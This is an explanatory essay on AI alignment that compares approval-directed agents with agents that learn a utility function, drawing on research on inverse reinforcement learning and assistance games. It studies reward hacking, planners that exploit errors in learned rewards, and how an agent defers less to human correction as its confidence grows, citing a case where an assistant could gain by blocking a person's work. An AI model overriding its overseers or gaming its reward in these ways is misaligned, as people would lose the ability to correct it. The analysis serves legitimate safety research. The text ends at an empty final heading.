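# Training an agent on approval or on a learned utility function: what it keeps of its own world model and planning

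## The parts of a decision and who supplies them

Approval-directed agents and utility learners are two designs for AI systems that act on people's behalf. An agent is any system that chooses actions in some environment, such as a chess program, a robot or a language model that can use a computer. An approval-directed agent takes the action that it predicts an overseer would rate highest. The overseer is the person, model or procedure that rates the agent's actions, and the rating is meant to cover an action's probable consequences as well as the action itself. A utility learner infers from people what they value and then works out for itself how to bring that about. Both designs try to solve the problem of getting a capable system to work towards the right goals, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) calls value specification. The review traces the approval-directed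 design to blog posts that Paul Christiano wrote in 2014.

In many situations the two designs choose the same action, but they choose differently when the agent and the overseer see the situation differently. It helps to locate the difference by dividing a decision into four parts: beliefs, an evaluation of outcomes, planning and a decision theory. A grower deciding when to plant, for example, needs beliefs about how likely a frost is and an evaluation of what each possible harvest would be worth to her. She has to plan through the weeks after planting, since nothing of value happens on the day itself. She also needs a decision theory, which is a rule that turns all this into a choice.

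### The four parts

An agent's world model consists of its beliefs about how the world is now and what each action would lead to. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the usual mathematical form, which is the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. An agent that cannot observe the whole state also needs a belief state, a probability distribution over what the hidden parts may be like, which it revises with every observation.

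The evaluation assigns numbers to outcomes, but this is not enough to choose an action, because an agent rarely knows which outcome an action will produce. Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of agency, argued in the *policy approval* thread on the forum LessWrong that anyone acting on a utility function also needs beliefs. The agent then maximises expected utility, which can be a poor proxy for utility if the beliefs are poor.

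Planning means comparing actions by their predicted later consequences, including what the agent itself will do later. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a standard decision tree, with choice nodes, where the agent picks the branch, and chance nodes, where each branch has a probability. A strategy assigns an action (or a lottery over actions) to every choice node. The best strategy may start with an action that seems pointless on its own.

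The decision theory is the rule that combines the rest. Philosophers often use the term more broadly; for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* it is as much a theory of beliefs and desires as of choice. The orthodox rule is to maximise expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

How to read "given a" remains open. Causal decision theory (CDT) weighs what the action would cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs what the world is probably like given that the agent takes it. An agent imagines each action in a hypothetical world. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes these worlds as tools that the agent builds from its beliefs, and the theories differ over how to build them. Two agents with the same beliefs and utilities can therefore choose differently. They seldom do in ordinary cases such as planting,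 where the date neither causes frost nor is a sign of it.

### Reward, return, value and utility

Most of the technical work on both designs comes out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical scores, and its vocabulary needs some care. A reward is the score for one step. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

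G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given way of acting, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then acts that way. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Murphy defines it relative to any way of acting. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a paper on what a system learns from human feedback, uses the advantage relative to the best way of acting, and "advantage" has that meaning from here on. It is zero for the best action and negative for every other.

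Murphy illustrates all of these with a small example. An agent in a corridor of five cells can move up or down. The episode ends at either end of the corridor. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. If the agent starts in the middle cell and γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 0.9 because the reward comes one move later. Moving up and then coming back delays the reward by two further moves, so moving up is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The value of the middle cell is 0.9, and the advantage of moving up is −0.171. Neither move gives an immediate reward, so the whole difference comes from planning.

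That difference disappears when γ = 0, because the agent counts only the reward for the present step and both moves from the middle cell score zero. Such an agent is called myopic. The difference also disappears when γ = 1, because the agent eventually reaches the goal after either move and the delay does not reduce the value of the reward.

A utility function ranks whole outcomes, and an outcome may be an entire history of the world. A reward function usually scores the present state and action, very often for only one task. Christiano, in an essay on the website Arbital, shows how much the two can differ with the example of a machine choosing a chess move. A person may have preferences about the move (castling looks best), its consequences (keep the bishop), the result of the game, whether people will respect the research team that built the machine, and ultimately living a fulfilling life.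 A reward for winning the game captures only one of these preferences. If an agent pursues that reward hard enough, the preferences that nobody wrote down can suffer. The agent is then reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that its designer would reject on understanding it.

The gap comes from the form of the reward as well as from what the designer forgot to include. Suppose a grower feeds her plants once a week for two weeks. Either of two fertilisers will do, but mixing them harms the plants. Let the reward depend only on the sack she opens that week, x for the first fertiliser and y for the second. Using the first for both weeks beats switching to the second only if 2x > x + y, so x > y. Using the second for both weeks beats switching to the first only if y > x. No reward can satisfy both conditions. A utility function over the whole fortnight can, by assigning 1 to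 either consistent plan and 0 to mixing, and so can a reward that also depends on a record of last week's sack. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward based only on the present state and action, and gives efficient algorithms that find such a reward when one exists.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) treats goals as preferences over probability distributions of whole histories. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), it shows that a per-step reward can represent such preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) introduces as the conditions under which an agent behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. The fifth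 concerns timing, roughly how the worth of a history relates to the worth of the same history one step later. Because a reward requires this extra condition, learning a reward function is a special case of learning a utility function, though the literature often uses the two terms loosely for the same thing.

### The two designs side by side

Write P_A for the agent's probabilities and Û for the utility function it has learned from people. The utility learner takes the action a that maximises

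Σ P_A(o | a) × Û(o).

The approval-directed agent takes the action that maximises

E_A[rating(a)],

the rating that the agent expects the overseer to give. If the overseer is a careful expected-utility reasoner with probabilities P_H and utilities U_H, the rating itself has the familiar form:

rating(a) = Σ P_H(o | a) × U_H(o).

The agent's probabilities appear in both designs. In the first they range over harvests, and in the second over ratings.

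| Part of the decision | Utility learner | Approval-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | The agent's own | The overseer's, contained in the rating |
| Evaluation of outcomes | Learned from people | The overseer's, contained in the rating |
| Planning over later steps | The agent's own | The overseer's foresight when rating |
| Decision theory | The agent's own | The overseer's way of weighing actions |

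People supply the evaluation in both designs, at least when the overseer is a person. With approval-direction, the other parts of the decision move from the agent to the overseer, so the choice between the designs affects capability as well as safety. Christiano accepts this limit on capability in the Arbital essay. He writes that approval-directed agents have only as much foresight as their user, and he thinks this is partly why they are robust.

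The planning row is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because forms of approval differ in how much of the agent's planning they include. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training agents one step at a time, describes several ways an overseer can rate an action. A cautious overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves an action only if it would help with that. A less cautious one estimates how useful the action is, assuming the agent will carry on, but without seeing what the agent will do. An overseer can also let the agent play the task out in a realistic simulator and rate the action by its consequences. The agent's own behaviour then supplies the later steps, and the overseer only judges the result.

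### Planting early or late

A hypothetical planting decision shows which parts of a decision pass between the agent and the overseer. Planting early yields a harvest worth 100 if there is no frost and 0 if there is. Planting late yields 60 for certain. The agent and the overseer agree on these values, but the agent, which has studied the weather records, puts the chance of frost at 20%, while the overseer puts it at 50%.

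The utility learner plants early because planting early is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, and planting late is worth 60.

The overseer rates the same two actions before anyone knows the weather. The overseer values planting early at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 and planting late at 60. An approval-directed agent that correctly predicts these ratings plants late.

The two choices differ because each design uses a different party's estimate of the chance of frost, not because anyone has the wrong values or either design has malfunctioned. Planting early is worth 100 × (1 − p) when the chance of frost is p, which equals 60 at p = 40%. The size of the disagreement therefore matters less than whether the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 40%. If the overseer had estimated 35%, both agents would plant early despite the disagreement.

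The advantages also depend on whose beliefs are used. On the agent's estimate, planting late has an advantage of −20. On the overseer's, planting late is the best action and planting early has an advantage of −10. A rating that takes later effects into account therefore depends on the rater's beliefs as well as their values, and we can't tell from a rating of 50 how much each contributed. Suppose another overseer agrees with the agent that frost has a 20% chance, but cares far more about food in a frost year, when everyone is short of it. This person values the early crop at 62.5 in a mild year and 0 after a frost, and the late crop at 37.5 in a mild year and 150 after a frost. Early planting comes to 0.8 × 62.5 = 50 and late planting to 0.8 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 150 = 60, the same ratings given by the overseer who thinks frost is more likely. Demski makes the general point in *Policy Alignment*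 (2018): assigning an event a very low probability and caring very little about what happens if it occurs can lead to all the same choices. A utility learner has to separate beliefs from values before it can replace the person's beliefs with its own, whereas an approval-directed agent can use the ratings without separating them.

### Three senses of keeping a world model

Whether the approval-directed agent keeps its world model depends on whether "keeping" means having the model, using it to predict ratings, or letting it determine the choice.

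Whether an agent has a model depends on what is inside it, and some agents have no explicit model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts model-free reinforcement learning, where the agent learns directly from experience which action is best in each state, with model-based reinforcement learning, where it also learns how the environment responds and uses that to plan. A utility learner as defined above needs some model to compute an expected utility. An approval-directed agent may not need a model of frost if past ratings are enough to predict the next one. But nothing in the design removes such a model, and the agent in the example has a good one.

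That agent also uses its beliefs to predict ratings, because the overseer's opinion is a fact about the world. Suppose it is unsure whether the overseer has read the new weather records. If so, the overseer also puts frost at 20% and will rate early planting at 80; if not, the rating will be 50. If the agent assigns probability q to the overseer having read them, it predicts a rating of 50 + 30q, which passes 60 once q exceeds one third. The agent's beliefs then affect what it does, but only through what they imply about the overseer. Demski gives beliefs the same role in his own proposal, in which an AI optimises its actions from the human's perspective. Such an AI needs its own beliefs only to estimate the human's probabilities and utilities, and it does not carry out a plan that it knows people would strongly disagree with. Demski considers his proposal similar to approval-directed agents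 but distinct from them.

Unlike the approval-directed agent, the utility learner lets its own world model settle the choice. Once the approval-directed agent is sure that the overseer still believes in a 50% chance of frost, its own estimate of 20% no longer affects when it plants. Even if it became more certain of the 20%, or better at forecasting in general, it would keep planting late until something changed the overseer's rating. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, describes the resulting limit in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026). In this design, the agent uses a learned imitation of the overseer as part of its own evaluation of plans, so the overseer's competence and knowledge constrain what the agent can do. His example is an AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and considers a line of research its overseer has never heard of. A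 faithful imitation of that overseer has no basis for rating the idea.

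## Learning a utility function and planning with it

A utility learner observes people's choices or asks them to compare alternatives. It assumes a model of how people choose, for instance that they usually take the better option but sometimes make mistakes. It looks for the reward or utility function that best explains the observed choices and comparisons under that model. It then plans with that function and its own world model.

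A common model of choice is the Boltzmann-rational one, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write in terms of the advantage A(s, a):

π(a | s) = exp(βA(s, a)) / Σ exp(βA(s, a′)), summed over the available actions a′.

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and β measures how reliably they pick the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the better one. In the middle cell of Murphy's corridor, where moving up has an advantage of −0.171, a person with β = 10 moves down about 85% of the time. The learner reverses this calculation, inferring from the 85% that β multiplied by the gap in advantage between the two moves is about 1.7. It needs to know β to work out the gap, because a person who cares twice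 as much and is half as reliable behaves the same way. When the data are comparisons, learners usually use the returns of the two courses of action instead of the advantages.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the simplest case, an expert who makes no mistakes. Call the expert's action in each state a₁. Let R be the list of rewards for the states, P₁ the table of transition probabilities when the expert acts, and P_a the table for some other action a. The values of the states satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average, which means that P₁V ≥ P_aV for every a. Substituting for V gives

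(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The learner knows everything in this inequality except R, but too many rewards satisfy it. For example, a reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore choose, among the rewards that fit, one under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. They can find it efficiently by linear programming.

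The two tables should describe what the expert expected to happen. If the learner fills them in with its own more accurate beliefs, it can misread the expert's mistake about the world as an unusual preference.

The ambiguity hardly matters for an agent that only has to match the expert in the same surroundings. The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

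### Assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the person a player in the same game as the robot. Later work calls this an assistance game. Both players act in a shared environment and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person observes θ. The two policies together should maximise

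E[Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)], summed over the time steps t.

The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and revises it as it watches the person act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally by tracking only this distribution and the current state. Its aim, to benefit the person, stays fixed. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make the coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

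In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects people to act this way concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.02 on her own items, but the robot would have taken her to be indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

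People who know that a robot is learning from them therefore have a reason to teach, so the assumption that they simply act optimally no longer holds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation with 500 random reward functions on a navigation grid. The robot learned a better policy from demonstrations chosen to teach than from those of an expert who simply acted optimally. It did best when it expected the person to be moderately reliable. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and it cannot tell apart the many reward functions that share one best path if it expects perfect behaviour.

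Assistance games are hard to compute. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows θ. Even so, experiments stayed at fewer than 20 possible goals until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In this game, an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

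The assistant, also called AssistanceZero, learns to predict the blueprint and the person's next moves. It then plans by tree search, trying out sequences of actions against those predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it with a simulated person on 1,000 episodes and compared it with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
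|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

With real players, AssistanceZero scored 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Players also needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often removed the other wrong ones on its own.

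Separating the goal from the planning seems to have mattered a lot. In an earlier test with a different simulated person, a standard model-free method built 0.0% of the house and its best variant built 7.2%, while AssistanceZero built 27.0%. Switching off the tree search after training made no difference (27.3%), so by then the network had learned what the search had found. These results come from a world where the designers knew the form of every possible goal and could compute the true reward during training. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought would be hard to apply in this game.

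### Using a learned reward in a changed world

The main advantage of learning a utility function is that the agent can keep using it when other things change. Suppose the utility learner that planted early at a 20% chance of frost gets a new forecast of 45%. The expected value of planting early falls from 80 to 55, below the 60 for planting late, so the agent switches without the grower teaching it anything new. It can also judge options that she never considered. If a frost cover would guarantee a harvest worth 85 after its cost, the agent can work out that buying one is better than either plan.

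This only works if the agent has learned what the person values and not just which actions suited the old circumstances. The two are easy to confuse. In the corridor example, suppose the agent moves by pressing a "down" or an "up" button. A person who wants to reach the bottom always presses "down". A reward for reaching the bottom explains this, but so does a reward equal to each move's advantage, which is 0 for "down" and negative for "up". If someone then swaps the wires so that each button does the opposite, an agent with the first reward works out that it should press "up". An agent with the second keeps pressing "down" and ends up at the top.

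The penalties are an instance of what researchers call potential shaping. Take any function Φ of the state that is zero where the episode ends, and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The best actions stay the same. In the corridor, setting Φ equal to the value function turns the reward for reaching the bottom into the penalties above. Under the new wiring, shaping is harmless if the reward depends on the cell where the agent actually arrives, but harmful if the learner ties the reward to the button, because the old wiring then becomes part of the reward.

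Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method to avoid this. One network learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent trains to make its own steps look like the expert's. The score inside the first network has the form

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

so that h can absorb the shaping and leave g as a reward that depends only on the state. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the transitions link the states closely enough, Fu and colleagues prove that the recovered reward equals the true one up to a constant. It then gives the right behaviour under any dynamics, that is, under any rule for how actions change the state.

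The first test used small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version, whose reward depended only on the state, recovered the true reward and behaved optimally after the transitions were replaced. A version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered advantages, and did only slightly better than random after the change. In the next test, the agent learned from an expert who went round a maze wall on the left, and the wall was then moved so that the agent had to go round on the right. Only the state-only version reached the goal consistently.

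In the hardest test, the researchers shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. An agent trained from scratch on the learned reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It averaged 130.3 over five runs, against −58.8 for a directly copied policy and 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. So an agent could still learn to move forwards from the learned reward, but it performed much worse than one trained on the true reward. The expert in all these tests was a program trained on the true reward, not a person with habits and mistakes.

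Restricting the reward to states lowered performance on a simulated running task with no change of environment, where the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8. A state-only reward cannot penalize the action itself, for example for the effort it takes.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to be even roughly right under another. The error can be as large as the error measure allows, even if the two sets are almost identical. A small change in the discount factor γ can cause an equally large error, because reward shaping depends on γ.

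Watching the expert in more than one environment helps. In the corridor example, the person presses "down" before the swap and "up" after it. Wanting to reach the bottom explains both choices, which a fixed preference for one button cannot. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives sufficient conditions for a learned reward to transfer to other dynamics. Demonstrations under at least two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can support transfer to any dynamics. Demonstrations from one expert in one environment can support transfer to small changes in the dynamics, but only under a further condition.

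In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environment for each new demonstration. It cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then chooses the one where a demonstration would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how many environments are available. In the experiments, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. For dynamics outside the available set, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations it gets. The guarantees also assume that the learner knows which features the reward depends on and how noisily the expert acts. If it is wrong about the noise, this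 adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

More data of the same kind often doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues sort reward functions into groups that a given kind of data cannot tell apart, even with unlimited observations. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the group serves the agent's purpose equally well, and a problem if the purpose separates them. With a known level of noise in people's choices, the groups are roughly these:

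| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| An expert who always takes a best action | Anything that keeps the same actions best, including shaping and rescaling |
| A Boltzmann-rational expert | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results while the average stays the same |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of action from one starting state | Shaping, and changes to steps that no such course can contain |
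| Noisy comparisons of fragments of different lengths | Changes to steps that can never happen |

Slips are informative because people slip more often when less is at stake. Comparing fragments of courses also reveals shaping that can't be detected by comparing complete courses from the same state. Over a complete course, the shaping terms cancel except for −Φ at the start, which is the same for every course from that state. In a fragment that stops halfway, a term for the last state also remains. For example, moving up or down from the middle cell earns 0 under the true reward, but under the shaped reward moving up earns −0.171 and moving down earns 0. If people compare fragments by adding up rewards, indifference between these two moves rules out the shaped reward.

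All of this assumes that the learner has the right model of human error. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the learner can't infer this model from behaviour alone and needs assumptions about human error from another source. Behaviour depends on both a reward function and a way of choosing, and the learner observes neither directly. A person who always walks to the bottom of the corridor may want to be there and choose well, or she may want to avoid the place and choose as badly as possible. Both explanations predict every step she takes, but an agent that accepts the second will try to keep her away from the bottom cell. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't tell the learner which is right, because a perfectly perverse chooser is about as simple to describe as a perfect one.

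The difficulty also appears in less extreme cases. Laidlaw and colleagues tested several models of how people build in their Minecraft game. A model that assumed nearly optimal play finished 79% of the house after three minutes, while real players had finished 25%. Its average error in predicting players' moves (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 12.23, against 1.98 for a model that combined planning with imitation of real players. The better model used 18 recorded building sessions by five people, which was enough for a game with a visible blueprint. It is much harder to check whether a model of human error is right when people's values can't be displayed as a blueprint.

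### Defining utility inside a learned world model

A utility function has to be defined over some description of the world. For the corridor, that description is a set of five cells, known in advance. A capable agent learns its own description and keeps changing it, so its builder has to specify what it should value before knowing how it will represent the world.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility from the state of the world according to the agent's model, and not directly from its observations. He wanted to prevent an agent from tampering with its own senses. If utility depends only on what the agent observes, an agent that can feed itself false observations can give itself a perfect score. In Hibbard's version the agent first learns a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then averages over the hidden histories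 z that the model considers possible:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

Suppose the agent earns 1 for correctly matching a hidden switch and 0 otherwise. If it is 90% sure of the switch's position, its expected utility is 0.9. If it blinds itself with false observations and its confidence falls to 50%, its expected utility falls to 0.5. It therefore has a reason to keep looking. Hibbard supports the idea with two small examples, not a general proof. He notes that the reason to keep looking disappears in a deterministic world the agent has already learned.

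The approach requires the designer's words to match something in the learned model. Hibbard gives the example of a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find structures in its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching. If the agent keeps learning, the matching structures may change.

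John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls a broader version of this the pointers problem. People's values concern things in their own model of the world, and some of those things may have no exact counterpart in a better model. For example, a grower may want hardy plants. An agent with a detailed model of genes, roots and soil may find a dozen quantities that each match part of what she means by "hardy", and a plan she has never seen can raise some of these quantities and lower others. So better beliefs make a learned utility function more useful only if the agent can translate the function's terms into its new model.

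### Small errors, strong planners and deference

A planner with an almost correct utility function can still make very bad choices, because it searches for the plan with the highest score, and that may be a plan the function overrates. Suppose a learned function is accurate except that it overrates one plan in a thousand by 100 points, enough to rank that plan above every sound one. The average error is only 0.1 points, and a test on typical plans would probably miss it. But with the same utility function, the planner is more likely to find an overrated plan the more plans it considers. The chance is about 1% with 10 random plans, 63% with 1,000, and above 99.99% with 10,000.

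In one variant of the Minecraft game, Laidlaw and colleagues gave a model-free assistant credit only for its own blocks instead of both players' blocks. They warn that this seemingly minor change could be dangerous, because the assistant can gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. The assistants they trained without planning barely helped, so they had little chance to act on this incentive, but a stronger planner might.

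Designers can reduce the problem by having the agent treat the function it was given only as evidence of the true reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes one such method, inverse reward design. The agent infers the probable true reward from the fact that a designer wrote this particular reward with a particular environment in mind. In experiments, this made undesirable behaviour less likely.

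Supporters of assistance games argue that an agent unsure of the utility function will let people correct it or switch it off. Let U be the value of a plan to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. If the person stops the plan exactly when U is negative, asking first is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting at once or of switching off. For example, if a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, acting at once is worth 2 on average and asking first is worth 8.

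But people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 14e, which is better than acting at once if e is below about 43%. Now suppose the agent has learned more and puts the chance of a bad plan at only 1%. Acting at once is worth 9.6, and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.2e, so the agent asks only if the person is wrong less than about 3% of the time. The agent defers because it expects to learn something from the answer, so it defers less as it becomes more confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

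Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot acts alone and can learn nothing more about θ, its best policy is to maximise reward for the average θ in its distribution. Uncertainty about values therefore doesn't by itself make an agent cautious when it can't learn more about them. In a version of their office-supplies example, a person makes two staples and the robot concludes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and one third. It then acts as if it knew that θ was one sixth.

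An agent that has become confident in the right utility function may do no harm by overruling a mistaken person. But an agent can also become confident because its model of human error is wrong, or because its candidate functions don't include the true one. If every candidate leaves out the condition of the soil, the agent can become certain of one of them and attribute the grower's objections to her unreliability.

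## Choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

An approval-directed agent only has to predict how its overseer would judge the actions open to it now, so it does not have to learn how good every possible outcome would be. Paul Christiano proposed the design in 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. He imagines a human overseer called Hugh, and the agent takes the action that Hugh would rate highest if he considered each one at length.

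Hugh rarely has to rate anything, so the agent can save him work even though his judgement sets the standard. One person can oversee many agents if they all act on predictions of what he would say. The hypothetical Hugh whose ratings the agent predicts can spend hours on a decision that the agent makes in a second, and he can have assistants, powerful computers and hindsight. Christiano prefers a few hours of reflection to an unlimited period, because a person who thought for long enough might end up with different priorities or decide that he was living in a simulation.

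In a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano compares an agent that maximises a utility function U over outcomes with one that maximises V(a), the extent to which the human operator would consider action a good upon reflection. To define U by reflection, someone would have to evaluate whole futures, perhaps billions of years long. To define V well enough to guide an AI, the person needs to know everything the AI knows, but doesn't need to know more. In his example, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the AI's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A, an overseer with the same evidence and enough time to think will also favour box A, and so can guide the AI correctly without knowing where the diamond is.

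### From answering questions to learning from examples

How a programmer would implement the rule depends on what the AI can already do. The easiest case in the 2014 Arbital essay is a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The program queries this system for the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh, the overseer, would give each action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The programmer can get a better overseer just by describing a different one in the query.

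At the other extreme, the system can judge only exact mathematical statements, such as whether an algorithm returns a given output. The programmer must then define "approval upon reflection" mathematically. Christiano had tried to write such definitions and was hesitant about them. He expected real systems to fall between the two extremes, sharing some but not all concepts with people.

In the third version, the agent learns what approval is from labelled examples. It keeps a probabilistic model of its observations and of the approval scores. At each time step it takes the action with the highest expected score for that step. Hugh can later score any action at any past step, including actions the agent did not take, and the agent updates its model. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high. He worried, among other things, that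 someone other than Hugh might enter scores, which could influence the agent as soon as it expected them. But this version most resembles modern machine learning, and he later thought that systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent could be approval-directed.

*Concrete approval-directed agents*, also on Arbital, describes a version that someone could program immediately. A learning algorithm A proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. In the other 1% of cases, a second algorithm B may challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, B scores 0 and the system carries it out. If B challenges it, a human operator examines the proposal with the help of other approval-directed agents. The operator scores A's proposal and B's challenge, each as +1 or −1, and A proposes a new action.

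If B thinks the operator will uphold a challenge with probability p, challenging earns it p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it gains by challenging whenever p is above one half. The operator examines at most 1% of the actions, but A still learns to choose as if someone were going to score every action, because unscored actions do not count in its training. Christiano expected the first attempts to perform poorly in most domains, partly because A has to justify its actions to a person. For example, a program that flies a drone can learn from how well the drone flies much more easily than it can learn to explain each motor movement.

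### The bridge

If the agent could predict Hugh's ratings exactly, Hugh could rate the best action 1 and every other action 0, and the agent would do whatever Hugh would have told it to do. Usually the agent is unsure and needs its world model to work out which ratings are likely. How Hugh uses the scale then matters a great deal.

In Christiano's example from the Arbital essay, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under it, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether this will happen. To put numbers on the choice, let the alternative be a detour, and let a collapse be 1,000 times as bad as the delay. Hugh could rate the two actions in either of these ways:

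| Rating scheme | Action | Rating if the bridge is sound | Rating if it would collapse | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1, the other 0 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Take the detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings reflect the stakes | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Take the detour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Under the first scheme, the agent crosses, and would do so at any chance of collapse below 50%, however many people were in the car, because the ratings show only which action is better in each case, not by how much. Under the second scheme, it takes the detour unless the chance of collapse is below 0.1%, which is the harm from the delay divided by the harm from a collapse.

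Christiano also suggests rating actions by what the agent knew when it chose them. Hugh would give crossing a high rating only if the agent knew that the bridge was safe, so crossing at a 1% risk would get a low rating even if the bridge held. He recommends using both remedies, though this one requires Hugh to know what the agent was thinking.

Ratings that reflect the stakes also give the agent a reason to ask Hugh. If asking lowers the rating a tenth as much as the detour does, the agent can ask and then cross or turn back depending on his answer, for an expected rating of about 0.9999. In high-stakes cases, Christiano would have Hugh sometimes require the agent to ask even when it knows the answer. An agent that has learned to do this will also ask when it mistakenly thinks it knows.

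The agent's own estimate of the danger settles this decision, whereas the agent's estimate of frost made no difference in the planting example. There, the agent expected the overseer to go on believing in a 50% chance of frost. Here, it expects the overseer to know the truth. If Hugh rates actions by his utilities U_H and knows what each would lead to, then

E_A[rating(a)] = Σ P_A(o | a) × U_H(o).

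This is the same calculation the utility learner makes, using the agent's probabilities and Hugh's utilities. So an approval-directed agent can still make full use of its world model for facts it expects the overseer to know when rating the action.

### The lesser of two abilities

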